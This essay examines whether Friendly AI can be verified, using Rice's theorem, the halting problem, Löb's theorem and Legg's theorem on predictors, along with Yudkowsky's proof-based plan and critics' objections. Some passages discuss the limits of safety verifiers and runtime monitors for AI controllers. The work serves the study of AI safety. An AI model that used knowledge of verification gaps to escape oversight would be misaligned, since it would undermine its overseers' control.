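# Rice's theorem, the halting problem and the claim that friendly AI cannot be verified

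## Friendly AI and the demand for proof

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence designed to be benevolent and to remain so as it changes itself. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), hoped for a mathematical proof that such a program would keep its goals. Critics have argued since the early debates that such a proof is impossible. They cite the undecidability of the halting problem and Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly sort all programs by any nontrivial feature of what they compute. The usual reply is that these results concern arbitrary programs, while a designer can choose a program built so that its properties can be proved. Later work toward such a proof ran into a different difficulty, which arises when a program has to trust a successor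 that reasons as it does.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He included systems far beyond that level, which ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard might work only for a while. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore depended on the AI's own goals being good and staying good.

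The second requirement is the troublesome one, because these programs were supposed to rewrite themselves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would then find further improvements, repeating the process until they far surpassed human intelligence. Such a program would have a long line of successors, each one turned into or built by the program before it, and the goals could go wrong at every step.

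### How small errors accumulate

If each rewrite independently has a probability p of damaging the goals, the probability that n rewrites all leave them intact is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). When p is one in a million, a single rewrite is almost perfectly safe. The probability that every rewrite is safe falls to 1/e, or about 37%, after a million rewrites and to about one in 22,000 after ten million.

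To be 99% confident of getting through a million rewrites without an error, a designer would need the chance of error per rewrite to be about one in a hundred million. Testing is a poor way to establish a rate that low, because supporting it at the usual 95% confidence would take about three hundred million trials without a failure.

Michael Wilson, director of research at Bitphase AI, concluded on a mailing list for AI researchers that any real uncertainty that compounds across self-modifications soon makes a probabilistic theory of Friendliness useless for a program that is improving itself rapidly. He preferred provable Friendliness. But if a fully formal theory turned out to be too hard, he thought designers might have to fall back on a hybrid, in which proofs narrow down the program's possible behaviour and a probabilistic calculation, perhaps with experimental evidence, covers the rest.

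The arithmetic is correct, but the premises are more doubtful. The calculation treats every mistake as permanent, yet a program that has made one may still have most of its old goals, and so a reason to find and repair it. Wilson allowed for such repairs, though he noted that they require the program to have an accurate description of what the theory of Friendliness was meant to achieve. The calculation also holds p constant. If the chance of error starts at one in a thousand and halves with each rewrite, the chances add up to less than two in a thousand, however many rewrites there are. A cautious program might also rewrite itself less often. The argument is therefore conditional. Failure is nearly certain if there are many rewrites, errors are lasting and independent, and p stays fixed at any value above zero.

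Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because it removes independent chances of failure. In a September 2005 message, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints, he granted that a proof does not bring certainty, since its axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, with "no independent sources of failure". Suppose a million rewrites each come with a proof from the same axioms, the same procedure checks them all, and the probability that the axioms or the procedure are faulty is q. If neither is faulty, every proved claim is true, so the probability that all million claims are true is at least 1 − q, the same bound as for a single rewrite.

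### The model of the computer chip

Yudkowsky set out the proposal in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), dates from August 2006, but the chapter is usually cited by its publication year, as Yudkowsky (2008).

He often met the objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could modify its own source code and break any constraint. He answers that being able to change one's goals does not give one a motive to do so. He says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. In the same way, a program would evaluate a change to its goals by the goals it has now.

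That deals with deliberate corruption. For accidents, the chapter turns to chip makers, who had to get 155 million transistors right and could not issue a patch afterwards. Testing cannot give them enough confidence, because a circuit that takes in two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs, far more than anyone could try. A proof covers all of them. For example, suppose a toy circuit is meant to triple a number x, and does so by adding x to itself and then adding x again. The identity (x + x) + x = 3x shows that this works for every x, without testing any values. Proofs about real chips are of the same kind but much longer.

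In Yudkowsky's account, a human engineer chooses the next lemma, an intermediate result worth proving. A complex theorem-proving program then generates a formal proof of the lemma, and a simple checker verifies each step. The theorem prover cannot do the whole job alone because the number of possible lines of argument grows exponentially. Humans somehow avoid this problem, but they should not be trusted to read ten billion steps without missing an error. Even short proofs can be wrong. MIRI mentions a four-page cryptography proof from 2007 whose error went unnoticed until other researchers broke the "provably secure" signature scheme that relied on it.

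Yudkowsky suggests that a true AI might combine the two abilities, inventing large changes to its own code as an engineer would and verifying them as a checker would. He offers this as one way an AI "might remain knowably stable in its goals" through many self-modifications, but says the chapter will not explore the idea in detail.

This is a suggestion based on an analogy with chip verification, and the analogy is loose in places. Chip engineers prove things about one finished design and have a specification to check it against. A self-improving program would have to prove things about successors that are cleverer than it is and that it has not yet designed. It would also have to be good at finding proofs. In the 2005 message, Yudkowsky hoped for deductive reasoning at least as efficient as a human mathematician's. He conceded that this might be as hard as building AI in the first place,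 but he did not consider that an objection because he already planned to build AI.

### What the proof was meant to establish

The planned theorem would state only that the program keeps its goals when it modifies itself, not that the world will turn out well.

In an earlier message, *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) defines Friendliness in the technical sense as an invariant (a condition that stays true through every change) that one can prove a self-improving program obeys. The assurance holds only for the given starting code and data, and only if the chips behave as their designer said. He splits the task into four problems. The researcher must find a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible, design a program that proves it follows a given invariant, find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and "intend something good."

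A proof about a program can be correct even if its terms fail to capture what the builders meant. Yudkowsky's example is a buildable version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises reward. Even if someone proved that the program would always maximise its "reward channel", the program might change what that phrase refers to, from a button that its makers press to a counter in its own memory that it can increase at will. The theorem would still be true but useless. The 2006 chapter classes this kind of error as philosophical failure, where the builders aim at the wrong target, rather than technical failure, where the code does not work the way they think it does and proof can help.

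Chip makers have a mild form of the same problem. *Mechanical Mathematical Methods for Microprocessor Verification* warns that proving a vacuous or flawed theorem is useless, and reports that there is no general agreement on what correctness should mean even for a microprocessor. MIRI expected friendliness to be much harder to specify, because doing so involves "a heavy dose of philosophy". Its staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people often took them to promise a 100% guarantee. Yet MIRI also held that an AI without a correctness proof "definitely won't work". This is a much stronger claim than the argument from accumulated error can support, because that argument assumes so much about the errors.

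The demand for proof has continued since the early debates. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring AI systems, even inscrutable ones, to supply a safety proof with each action they recommend. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested to the British research funder ARIA a combination of scientific world-models and mathematical proofs.

### Programs, questions and proofs

The objection from computability uses ordinary words in exact senses. A *program* is a finite text of instructions. Its *input* is a finite string of symbols it receives at the start, and its *output* is the string it has written when it halts. Since a program is itself a string of symbols, it can be the input of another program, so we can ask for a program that judges programs.

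A *Turing machine* is the standard mathematical model of computation, introduced by Alan Turing in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine either halts or runs forever. This simple machine can compute anything that a program in an ordinary programming language can. An *algorithm* is a procedure definite enough for a Turing machine to carry out.

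A program may run forever on some inputs, so in general it computes a *partial function*, which assigns an output to each input on which the program halts and no output to the others. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, a program that multiplies x by three computes the same function as one that calculates x + x + x.

A yes-or-no question about the members of a class is *decidable* if a single algorithm halts with the right answer for every member. For example, whether a program's text contains more than a thousand symbols is decidable. The term is not useful for a single program, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be correct, even if nobody can tell which.

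A question is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. While the algorithm is still running, an observer cannot tell from this alone whether the answer is no or the algorithm needs more time to reach "yes".

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check; here it is always strong enough for arithmetic. A *proof* is a finite list of statements ending in the theorem, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. *Proof checking* means confirming that each statement in the list meets this condition. This process always finishes, so whether a given text is a proof of a given statement is decidable. Whether a statement has a proof is semi-decidable, because a machine that tries every text in order of length will find a proof if there is one but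 will search forever if there is none.

Checking a proof takes patience but no insight, so length is little obstacle when a machine does the checking. *large proofs* discusses a mathematical result that came with a 13-gigabyte file of machine-generated reasoning. The mathematicians who checked the article did not need to read the file line by line, and the post describes its steps as "incredibly atomic and dumb".

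### A program that must never output H

One small example is enough for everything that follows. A program is *safe* if it never outputs the symbol H on any input. H represents the one command that a controller must never send. A program that runs forever outputs nothing, so it counts as safe. If a controller emits symbols as it runs, one can treat the run as ending with output H when H first appears.

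It is easy to see that a program that always prints 0 is safe. It is harder to see this for a program of a dozen lines that ignores its input, searches for positive whole numbers with a^n + b^n = c^n, where n is greater than 2, and outputs H if it finds them. This program is also safe, but proving that means proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries.

Unsafety, at least, is semi-decidable. A checker can run the program for one step on the first possible input, then two steps on each of the first two, three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This procedure eventually detects H if the program outputs it on any input, but never ends if the program is safe.

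Safety in this sense is far simpler than friendliness, because it has an exact definition that does not involve human values or the physical world. This makes it a useful property for studying impossibility, since a proof that safety is undecidable can be extended to friendliness. Let H be an act that any definition of friendliness forbids, and consider programs that are friendly in every other respect. Such a program is friendly exactly when it is safe. An algorithm that could decide friendliness for all programs could therefore decide safety for these, so if no algorithm can decide safety for these, none can decide friendliness for all programs. However, a proof that a program never outputs H shows very little about whether the program is friendly.

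## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem say

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This was one of the first questions shown to be undecidable. Asking whether a program is safe is nearly the same question, with H in place of 0.

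The halting problem, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input, is more famous. Textbooks usually credit it to the same paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur there and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. They trace the familiar proof to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name to Martin Davis's 1958 book. The halting and printing problems are almost identical. We can turn halting into printing by making the program print a special symbol just before it halts, and printing into halting by making it halt as soon as it prints the symbol.

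### Why no program can decide halting

Suppose there were a program T that takes any program p and any input x, and always halts with the right answer, either "halts" or "runs forever". We could then use T to build another program, q. When q receives a program p as input, it runs T to find out whether p halts when given its own text. A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own source code. If T outputs "halts", q loops forever, and if T outputs "runs forever", q halts.

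When q runs on its own text, it runs forever if T outputs "halts" and halts if T outputs "runs forever". T is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

Mathematicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation, and a table shows why. List all programs down the side and their texts along the top, and record whether each program halts on each text. With some invented entries, the corner of the table might look like this:

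| | text of p₁ | text of p₂ | text of p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | halts | forever | halts |
| p₂ | halts | halts | forever |
| p₃ | forever | forever | forever |
| q | forever | forever | halts |

The row for q reverses the diagonal, so q differs from p₁ on the first text, from p₂ on the second, and so on. Since the list contains all programs and q differs from each of them, q cannot be a program. T is the only part of q that might not be a program, so T cannot be one either.

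In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had once given him a proof that the halting problem is undecidable, in a railway carriage. He promptly forgot it and worried that it must be long or complicated. The proof he published takes only a few lines. It uses a routine that runs a supposed halting tester on its own code, then does the opposite of what the tester predicts.

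The argument is also constructive. It shows how to write, for any proposed halting tester, a program q on which that tester gives a wrong answer or no answer. Another tester might handle this q correctly, but the same method produces a different q on which that tester fails.

In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) led a theorem-proving program to a proof by suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas. Yudkowsky later described much the same division of labour for computer chips. So although no program can decide halting for all programs, a program can verify a statement about all programs, such as this theorem.

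### Why no program can decide safety

To show that safety is undecidable too, it is enough to show that anyone who could decide it could also decide halting. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program Q with these instructions:

1. Ignore the input.
2. Run M on w, and discard everything M outputs.
3. If M halts, output H.

If M halts on w, even after a billion years, Q eventually reaches the third line and outputs H, whatever its own input was. If M never halts on w, Q never gets past the second line and outputs nothing. So Q is safe exactly when M never halts on w. (The second line discards M's output because M might emit an H along the way without ever halting, which would make Q unsafe for the wrong reason.)

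Suppose an algorithm could decide safety for all programs. To find out whether M halts on w, we would write Q and run the algorithm on it. The answer "unsafe" would mean that M halts, and "safe" would mean that it does not. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

The method works even when M runs forever, because nobody has to run M or Q. Writing Q only means pasting the texts of M and w into a template. *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 6* (2002), a post on a blog about the theory of computation, stresses that converting one program into another is computable even when neither of them halts.

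For example, let M search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Then Q is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Goldbach proposed it in 1742, and mathematicians failed to settle it for more than two and a half centuries. A decider for safety would settle it mechanically, along with every other claim that a search through the whole numbers will find nothing.

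### Rice's theorem and its conditions

The argument depends little on H, and Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. In its modern form, Rice's theorem states that for any *semantic*, *non-trivial* property of programs, no single algorithm always halts and correctly determines, for every program, whether the program has the property.

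A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) give the example of computing n + 1 from n. Infinitely many programs do this, and a semantic property must hold for all of them or for none. Safety is a semantic property, and it is also non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it.

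*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves a slightly different version, about the set of all outputs a program can produce rather than the partial function it computes. This version suits the running example because a program is safe exactly when H is not in its set of outputs.

The proof generalises the construction of Q. Suppose that a program that never halts on any input has the property in question, as it does when the property is safety. Because the property is non-trivial, some program b lacks it. Now let Q run M on w, discard the output, and then run b on Q's own input. If M never halts, Q computes the same function as the program that never halts, and so has the property. If M halts, Q computes the same function as b, and so lacks it. The proof relies here on the property being semantic, because Q and b must get the same verdict even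 though their texts differ. Deciding the property would therefore decide halting. If the program that never halts lacks the property, the same argument works with a b that has it.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states Rice's theorem as an equivalence: a property of computable functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial, meaning that all computable functions have it or none do. The paper's example is the property of being computable by an "intelligent moral machine". If some computable functions have that property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the function it computes has the property.

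### What happens without each condition

All six conditions matter, and dropping any one of them can change the answer.

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and many other properties are decidable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, mentions having fewer than a million states and halting within 100 steps. The second concerns behaviour but is not semantic, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. A checker can decide it by simulating the program for 100 steps on every possible string of 100 input symbols, since the program has no time to read more. However, a property that is not semantic can still be undecidable. Whether a program ever executes its last line depends on how the program is written, but deciding this for Q would again decide whether M halts.

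If the property is *trivial*, an algorithm can give the same answer for every program. For example, every program computes a computable function, so an algorithm that checks for this property can always answer "yes".

Safety is decidable for some restricted classes of programs but not for others. It is decidable for programs that have no loops and read at most ten symbols of input, because a checker can try every case. Rice proved that admitting only programs that always halt is not enough to make it decidable. For example, a program can take a number n, run M on w for n steps, and output H if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, yet it is safe exactly when M never halts on w. Rice extended the result to the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they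 start.

Rice's theorem rules out *one algorithm* that works for all programs, but other methods may still work in individual cases. Rice wrote that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". Turing had similarly remarked that, as far as he knew, it might be possible to calculate any given number of digits of a sequence that no machine can compute, but not by a uniform process. After enough digits, one would need an essentially new method. For any finite list of programs, there is an algorithm that decides safety, since a table of the right answers would do, but the theorem doesn't show how to find that table.

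If the algorithm need not *always halt*, it can detect every unsafe program by running it, as the earlier checker did. If it need not be *always right*, it can err only by refusing safe programs. A verifier that refuses every program is sound, though useless. Hamlen and colleagues give a more useful example, a checker for halting that accepts only programs that halt within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it refuses every halting program that takes longer. A sound verifier for safety can likewise accept a great many programs, but it cannot accept all the safe ones and also halt with a refusal for all the rest.

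The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has.

### Programs that run without end

Operating systems, and presumably advanced AI systems, are meant to keep running while they take in new input. If a program's output counts only when it halts, all controllers that never halt compute the same partial function, the one with no outputs, whether they behave well or badly. Rice's theorem about partial functions then cannot be applied directly, because no property of that function distinguishes the well-behaved controllers from the others.

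One solution is a richer model. Hamlen and colleagues give each program an input tape, which may be endless and is revealed only as the program runs, and a separate tape that records its observable actions. In one of their examples, a program must never write to the part of a disk that the computer uses to start up. They conclude that guaranteeing in advance that a program will never perform a prohibited action is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

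*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) instead represents interaction as a function. Its input is the code of a task and a string of random symbols, and its output is the history of what the agent and its environment did. Rice's theorem then applies to properties of this function. But each history is finite, so a claim about a controller that never stops has to be a claim about histories of every length.

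For safety, we can avoid the translation by adapting Q. We start with a controller F that runs forever, responds to its inputs, and never outputs H. We then build a second controller that behaves like F but also runs one step of M on w between actions, and outputs H if M halts. The second controller is safe exactly when M never halts on w, so safety is undecidable for programs of this kind too.

The same construction completes the earlier argument about friendliness, provided F is friendly and running it slightly more slowly does no harm. The new controller is then friendly exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can decide friendliness for all programs. The only exception is if no program is friendly, because then the answer is always no.

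### Safe programs are harder to recognise than unsafe ones

The earlier checker eventually detects every unsafe program. More generally, by Rice's first theorem, a machine can list all the programs that output k, for any number k.

There is no corresponding procedure for safe programs. Suppose there were one that halted with "safe" for every safe program and never for an unsafe one. We could alternate steps of it with steps of the search for H. Every program is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two would eventually finish and give the right answer. We could then decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible.

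Rice proved a stronger version. It concerns procedures that confirm every program with some semantic property and never confirm a program without it. If such a procedure exists and a program that outputs nothing has the property, then all programs have it. A program that outputs nothing is safe, but some programs are not, so no such procedure exists for safety.

Still, many safe programs are easy to recognise. If a machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same symbols on its tape and its head on the same square, it will repeat itself forever. Hamkins and Nenu note that an observer can detect such a loop when it occurs. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating, such as an endless search through larger and larger numbers.

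This difference between safe and unsafe programs helps anyone who can supervise a program while it runs. Hamlen and colleagues describe monitors that look one step ahead and intervene when the program is about to take a prohibited action. Such a monitor can prevent H without predicting whether the program would ever output it. But it usually slows the program down, and it may intervene arbitrarily late, perhaps when a task is half finished and someone has to undo the work. It also gives no advance assurance that the program can do its job without interruption.

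### From undecidable to unprovable

The results so far concern algorithms that decide safety, but friendly AI's proponents wanted proofs. No formal system, however strong, can prove every safe program safe, even if we allow a long time to find the proofs. The reason is the same, because a machine can search for proofs.

Turing had already observed that if a formal system could prove or disprove every formula, a machine could find out whether a given formula is provable by generating all the proofs in turn until the formula or its negation appeared.

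This applies to safety. Suppose a formal system proves every safe program safe and is sound, meaning it never proves an unsafe program safe. Then a procedure could decide whether any given program is safe by alternating between the earlier checker's search for H and a search for a proof that the program is safe. The first search succeeds if the program is unsafe and the second if it is safe, so the procedure always halts with the right answer. Since no procedure can decide safety, every sound formal system fails to prove the safety of some program that never outputs H.

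The system must miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add an axiom for each one stating that it is safe. These axioms would be true and a machine could still check the proofs, so the enlarged system would be sound and miss nothing, which we have just seen is impossible.

There is no similar gap for unsafe programs. Hamkins and Nenu explain that if a program actually prints a symbol, ordinary arithmetic can prove that it does, because one can write down the finite computation and check each step. Soundness about safety is therefore a weaker assumption than it seems, since every consistent system of this strength has it. If a program outputs H, the system can prove that it does, so the system would contradict itself if it also proved the program safe.

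This establishes that for every formal system there is a safe program that the system cannot prove safe. Every safe program can still be proved safe in some sound formal system, because we can add the statement that it is safe to arithmetic as an axiom. That proof is one line long, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that the program is safe. The difficulty is to find axioms that are strong enough for the program in question and that we have independent reason to trust.

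### A safe program that its verifier cannot accept

The argument so far shows that missed programs exist without producing one. To construct an example, take any verifier V and write a program D that does the following, whatever its input:

1. Reconstruct the text of D.
2. Run V on that text.
3. If V accepts, output H. If V halts with any other result, output 0.

D can produce its own text in the first step without circularity, because it does not need to contain a complete copy of itself. It can contain a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template in quotation marks. Following the instruction produces the full text, including the quoted template. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can obtain its own text in some way like this.

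V may accept D, refuse it, halt without a verdict, or never halt. These are the only possibilities:

| Result of running V on D | What D does | Is D safe? | What follows about V |
|---|---|---|---|
| V accepts | outputs H | no | V is not sound |
| V refuses | outputs 0 | yes | V is not complete |
| V halts without a verdict | outputs 0 | yes | V is not complete |
| V never halts | runs forever and outputs nothing | yes | V is not complete |

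If V is sound, the first row cannot occur, so V never accepts D. In each of the other rows, D is safe because V does not accept it.

V could also take a proof as input along with the program. D can then be written to go through every possible text, run V on D together with that text, and output H as soon as V accepts. If V accepted any text as a proof of D's safety, D would eventually find that text and output H, so V would have accepted an unsafe program. So if V is sound, no such text exists, and D searches forever without output. When V is the proof checker for a formal system, this D is an explicit example of a safe program that the system cannot prove safe.

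*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a short proof of Rice's theorem that uses a similar trick. The proof takes one program that has the property and one that lacks it, then constructs a third program that runs the supposed decider on the third program's own text. If the answer is "yes", the third program imitates the one that lacks the property, and if the answer is "no", it imitates the one that has it, so the decider is wrong either way. D is the special case in which the first two programs output H and 0.

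D is an artificial program, and it is a problem only for the verifier it contains. If V refuses D, then D always outputs 0, so it computes the same function as a one-line program that prints 0. V may well accept the one-line program. Its refusal of D therefore reflects how D is written, not what D would do. We could also build a second verifier that works like V except that it accepts D. It is sound if V is, but it cannot accept the program built from it in the way D was built from V.

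We can tell that D is safe because we have assumed that V is sound, and this reasoning is simple enough for a formal system to carry out. If V is the system's own proof checker, and the system could prove that V is sound, it could then prove that D is safe. D would then find the proof and output H. So a consistent system cannot prove that its own proofs of safety are always correct. This follows from Löb's theorem, a more general result.

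## The objection in the Friendly AI debates

The people who used these theorems to argue against Friendly AI mostly wrote on mailing lists, blogs and magazine sites, and they seldom stated the theorems' conditions. Their objections also differed. Shane Legg doubted that anyone could prove that a powerful AI was friendly, while John Clark thought a mind with fixed goals would get stuck.

### Legg's sketch and Legg's theorem

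Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, sketched an argument around 2006 that nobody could prove an AI friendly. The account is second-hand, from a critic of Friendly AI who wrote about ten years later that Legg had thought he had the outline of a proof, but that it turned out not to be solid. One reader took the main idea to be that proving an AI powerful and safe would include proving it powerful, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem (by which every consistent formal system leaves some truths about numbers unproved) makes that impossible.

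If that was the idea, it has a gap, because someone could prove that an AI is safe if it is powerful, or prove that it is safe without determining how powerful it is.

Legg did prove a valid theorem about powerful programs in 2006, but it concerns prediction rather than friendliness. The paper now circulates with a later date, as Legg (2018), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* It defines a predictor as a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and always halts with a guess at the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Let us call a predictor n-powerful if it learns every sequence of complexity n or less.

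Every predictor fails on some sequence, and the proof is another diagonal argument. The first symbol of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses before it has seen anything. Each later symbol is the opposite of what it guesses after seeing the symbols so far, so the predictor is wrong every time. For a predictor that always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111… The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short fixed routine, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. An n-powerful predictor must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more, because if it were much simpler, the sequence it fails on would be one of those it has to learn. Legg also shows that n-powerful predictors exist for every n and need not be much longer than n bits.

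Now suppose that a formal system could prove, of some particular predictor, that it is n-powerful. We could write a program that goes through all proofs until it finds one of this kind and then outputs the predictor. This search program needs only a fixed text and the number n, and it takes about 30 bits to write down n when n is a million. So a short program would produce a predictor that no program much shorter than a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. Legg concludes that above some bound m, the system cannot prove any predictor n-powerful, although infinitely many are. He estimates that m is in the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, and a thousand bits is only 125 bytes. (The proof assumes that what the system proves about predictors is true, which is slightly more than the consistency that the theorem mentions.)

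Rice's theorem implies that every sound formal system fails to verify some safe programs, but such a system may still verify the ones we want. Legg's theorem is stronger in this respect, because it applies to every n-powerful predictor once n is large enough. A critic of Friendly AI would need a similar theorem about friendliness instead of predictive power.

Legg's theorem does not supply it, as the running example shows. We can give an n-powerful predictor a last line that replaces any output other than 0 or 1 with 0. The new program predicts exactly as well as the old one, and it is easy to prove that it never outputs H. So the formal system can prove that the new program is safe, even though it cannot prove that the program is powerful.

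Even as a claim about power, the theorem is narrower than it seems. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which, from some n onwards, a program can write the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. The predictor is hopelessly slow because it tries all programs of up to n bits. The theorem therefore depends on sequences that repeatedly exceed this limit, which is more than 10^30 steps for the hundredth symbol. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute.

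He nevertheless extended the result to reinforcement learners, programs that learn to act so as to collect rewards, because they have to predict those rewards. He thought that at some point the development of very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour".

### Fixed goals and infinite loops

John Clark's objection concerns what a mind with fixed goals could do, whether or not anyone proves anything about it. He made it in 2009 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. In a reply there, *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, Robin Lee Powell (2009) took Clark to be worried about a mind that keeps trying the same thing even when this leads to an infinite loop. Powell was arguing against Clark, but his summary fits what Clark himself wrote before and after.

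Ten years earlier, Clark (1999), in *Objective morality*, imagined that objective morality exists but that nobody can prove it in a finite number of steps. An AI told to settle this question before doing anything else would search forever, and it might not even be able to prove that the search is futile. Clark concluded that it would be unwise to hardwire an AI to keep working on any problem until it finds the answer.

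Clark (2024) later made the claim more general in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a letter he sent to the journal *Science*. He doubted that any intelligence, human or machine, could stay sane with a top goal it can never alter. The goal might turn out to be impossible or ridiculous, or lead to an infinite loop. He suggested that boredom evolved for this reason, and pointed out that humans have no unalterable top goal, not even self-preservation. If he is right, Yudkowsky's plan fails before the question of proof comes up, because he wanted the AI's goals to survive every rewrite.

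This is partly correct, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends, and no algorithm can recognise every such search. But Powell replied that a mind that repeats a futile attempt forever "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron", and that giving up is itself an ordinary computation. A program can run a second thread alongside its main one to detect when work is making no progress and switch to something else. Powell argued that getting bored is computationally no different.

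For example, suppose an AI has the fixed goal of curing as many patients as it can, and a list of research questions that might help. It gives each question a million steps, then goes through the list again with two million steps each, then four million, and so on. It eventually answers every question that a finite search can answer, and no question blocks the others. The AI repeatedly abandons tasks without changing its goal. Clark's argument works only against a goal such as "settle this question before you do anything else, however long it takes", and an AI with that goal that searches forever is doing what its designer asked.

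No rule for boredom can be perfect, though. Suppose a rule could calculate, for every search, a deadline after which success is impossible. We could then decide whether any search will ever succeed by running it until the deadline, which would solve the halting problem. So every rule that a program can follow will give up on some searches that would have succeeded, or persist with some that are hopeless. Making the goals flexible does not help because, as Powell remarked, a mind without a fixed goal system is still subject to the halting problem.

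Clark had a separate argument from unpredictability, based on a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one. Fabulich (2000), replying in *Re: Immortality*, quotes a December 2000 message in which Clark said that whether this program ever stops may be "unknowable even in theory". Clark (2000), in *Re: Immortality*, defended the example later the same day. By 2024 he was using it against AI safety in general, arguing that since nobody can predict even this simple machine, nobody will ever predict how a superintelligent computer will treat us.

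That does not follow, because longer programs are not always harder to predict. If we add a line at the top of Clark's program that prints 0 and halts, the program gets longer and its behaviour becomes obvious. The example does show that a few lines of code can hide a very hard question, but it leaves open whether a program that someone wrote in order to be understood would hide one. (Powell also objected that real computers have finite memory, which is a separate issue.)

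### The argument in five steps

In December 2012, Mark Waser, with Peter Rothman of *H+ Magazine*, put the objection as a choice in which a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but never both. The article presents Yudkowsky's side mainly in Waser's paraphrase, so it is better evidence of what the critics believed than of how Yudkowsky would have answered.

None of these writers set out a complete argument from Rice's theorem. Put together, the objection runs roughly as follows:

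1. Friendliness is a semantic property.
2. Friendliness is non-trivial.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides for all programs whether they are friendly.
4. Therefore nobody can prove that the AI in question is friendly.
5. Even if someone could prove it of the first version, self-modification turns that version into an arbitrary program, about which nobody can prove anything.

Friendliness is only approximately a semantic property, because it can also depend on timing. A car's controller that brakes a second late may compute the same function as one that brakes in time. A definition of friendliness might also require good motives, and two programs can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Friendliness is still undecidable under any definition that forbids H, because checking the earlier controller, which outputs H if M halts, would require determining whether M halts.

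Friendliness is also non-trivial, unless no program is friendly. A critic who holds that view has a much more serious objection to Friendly AI and does not need Rice's theorem. These two premises imply that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is friendly.

The first error is in the fourth step, which changes the order of the quantifiers. Rice's theorem implies that for every proposed algorithm there is a program on which it fails. The objection requires a particular program, the AI, on which every method of proof fails. Similarly, for every locksmith there may be a lock he cannot open, but it does not follow that there is a lock no locksmith can open. The step is invalid as it stands, because the same reasoning would show that nobody can prove the safety of a one-line program that prints 0.

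To repair the objection, a critic would have to show that the AI is one of the programs whose friendliness cannot be proved. The critic could either find a hard question in its code, like Fermat's last theorem in the earlier example, or establish a result like Legg's, that *every* AI above some level of ability is beyond proof. Legg seems to have been attempting something like this in the sketch, which makes it more interesting than a bare appeal to Rice's theorem, but the argument failed. Without such a result, a designer can still look for a program whose friendliness is provable.

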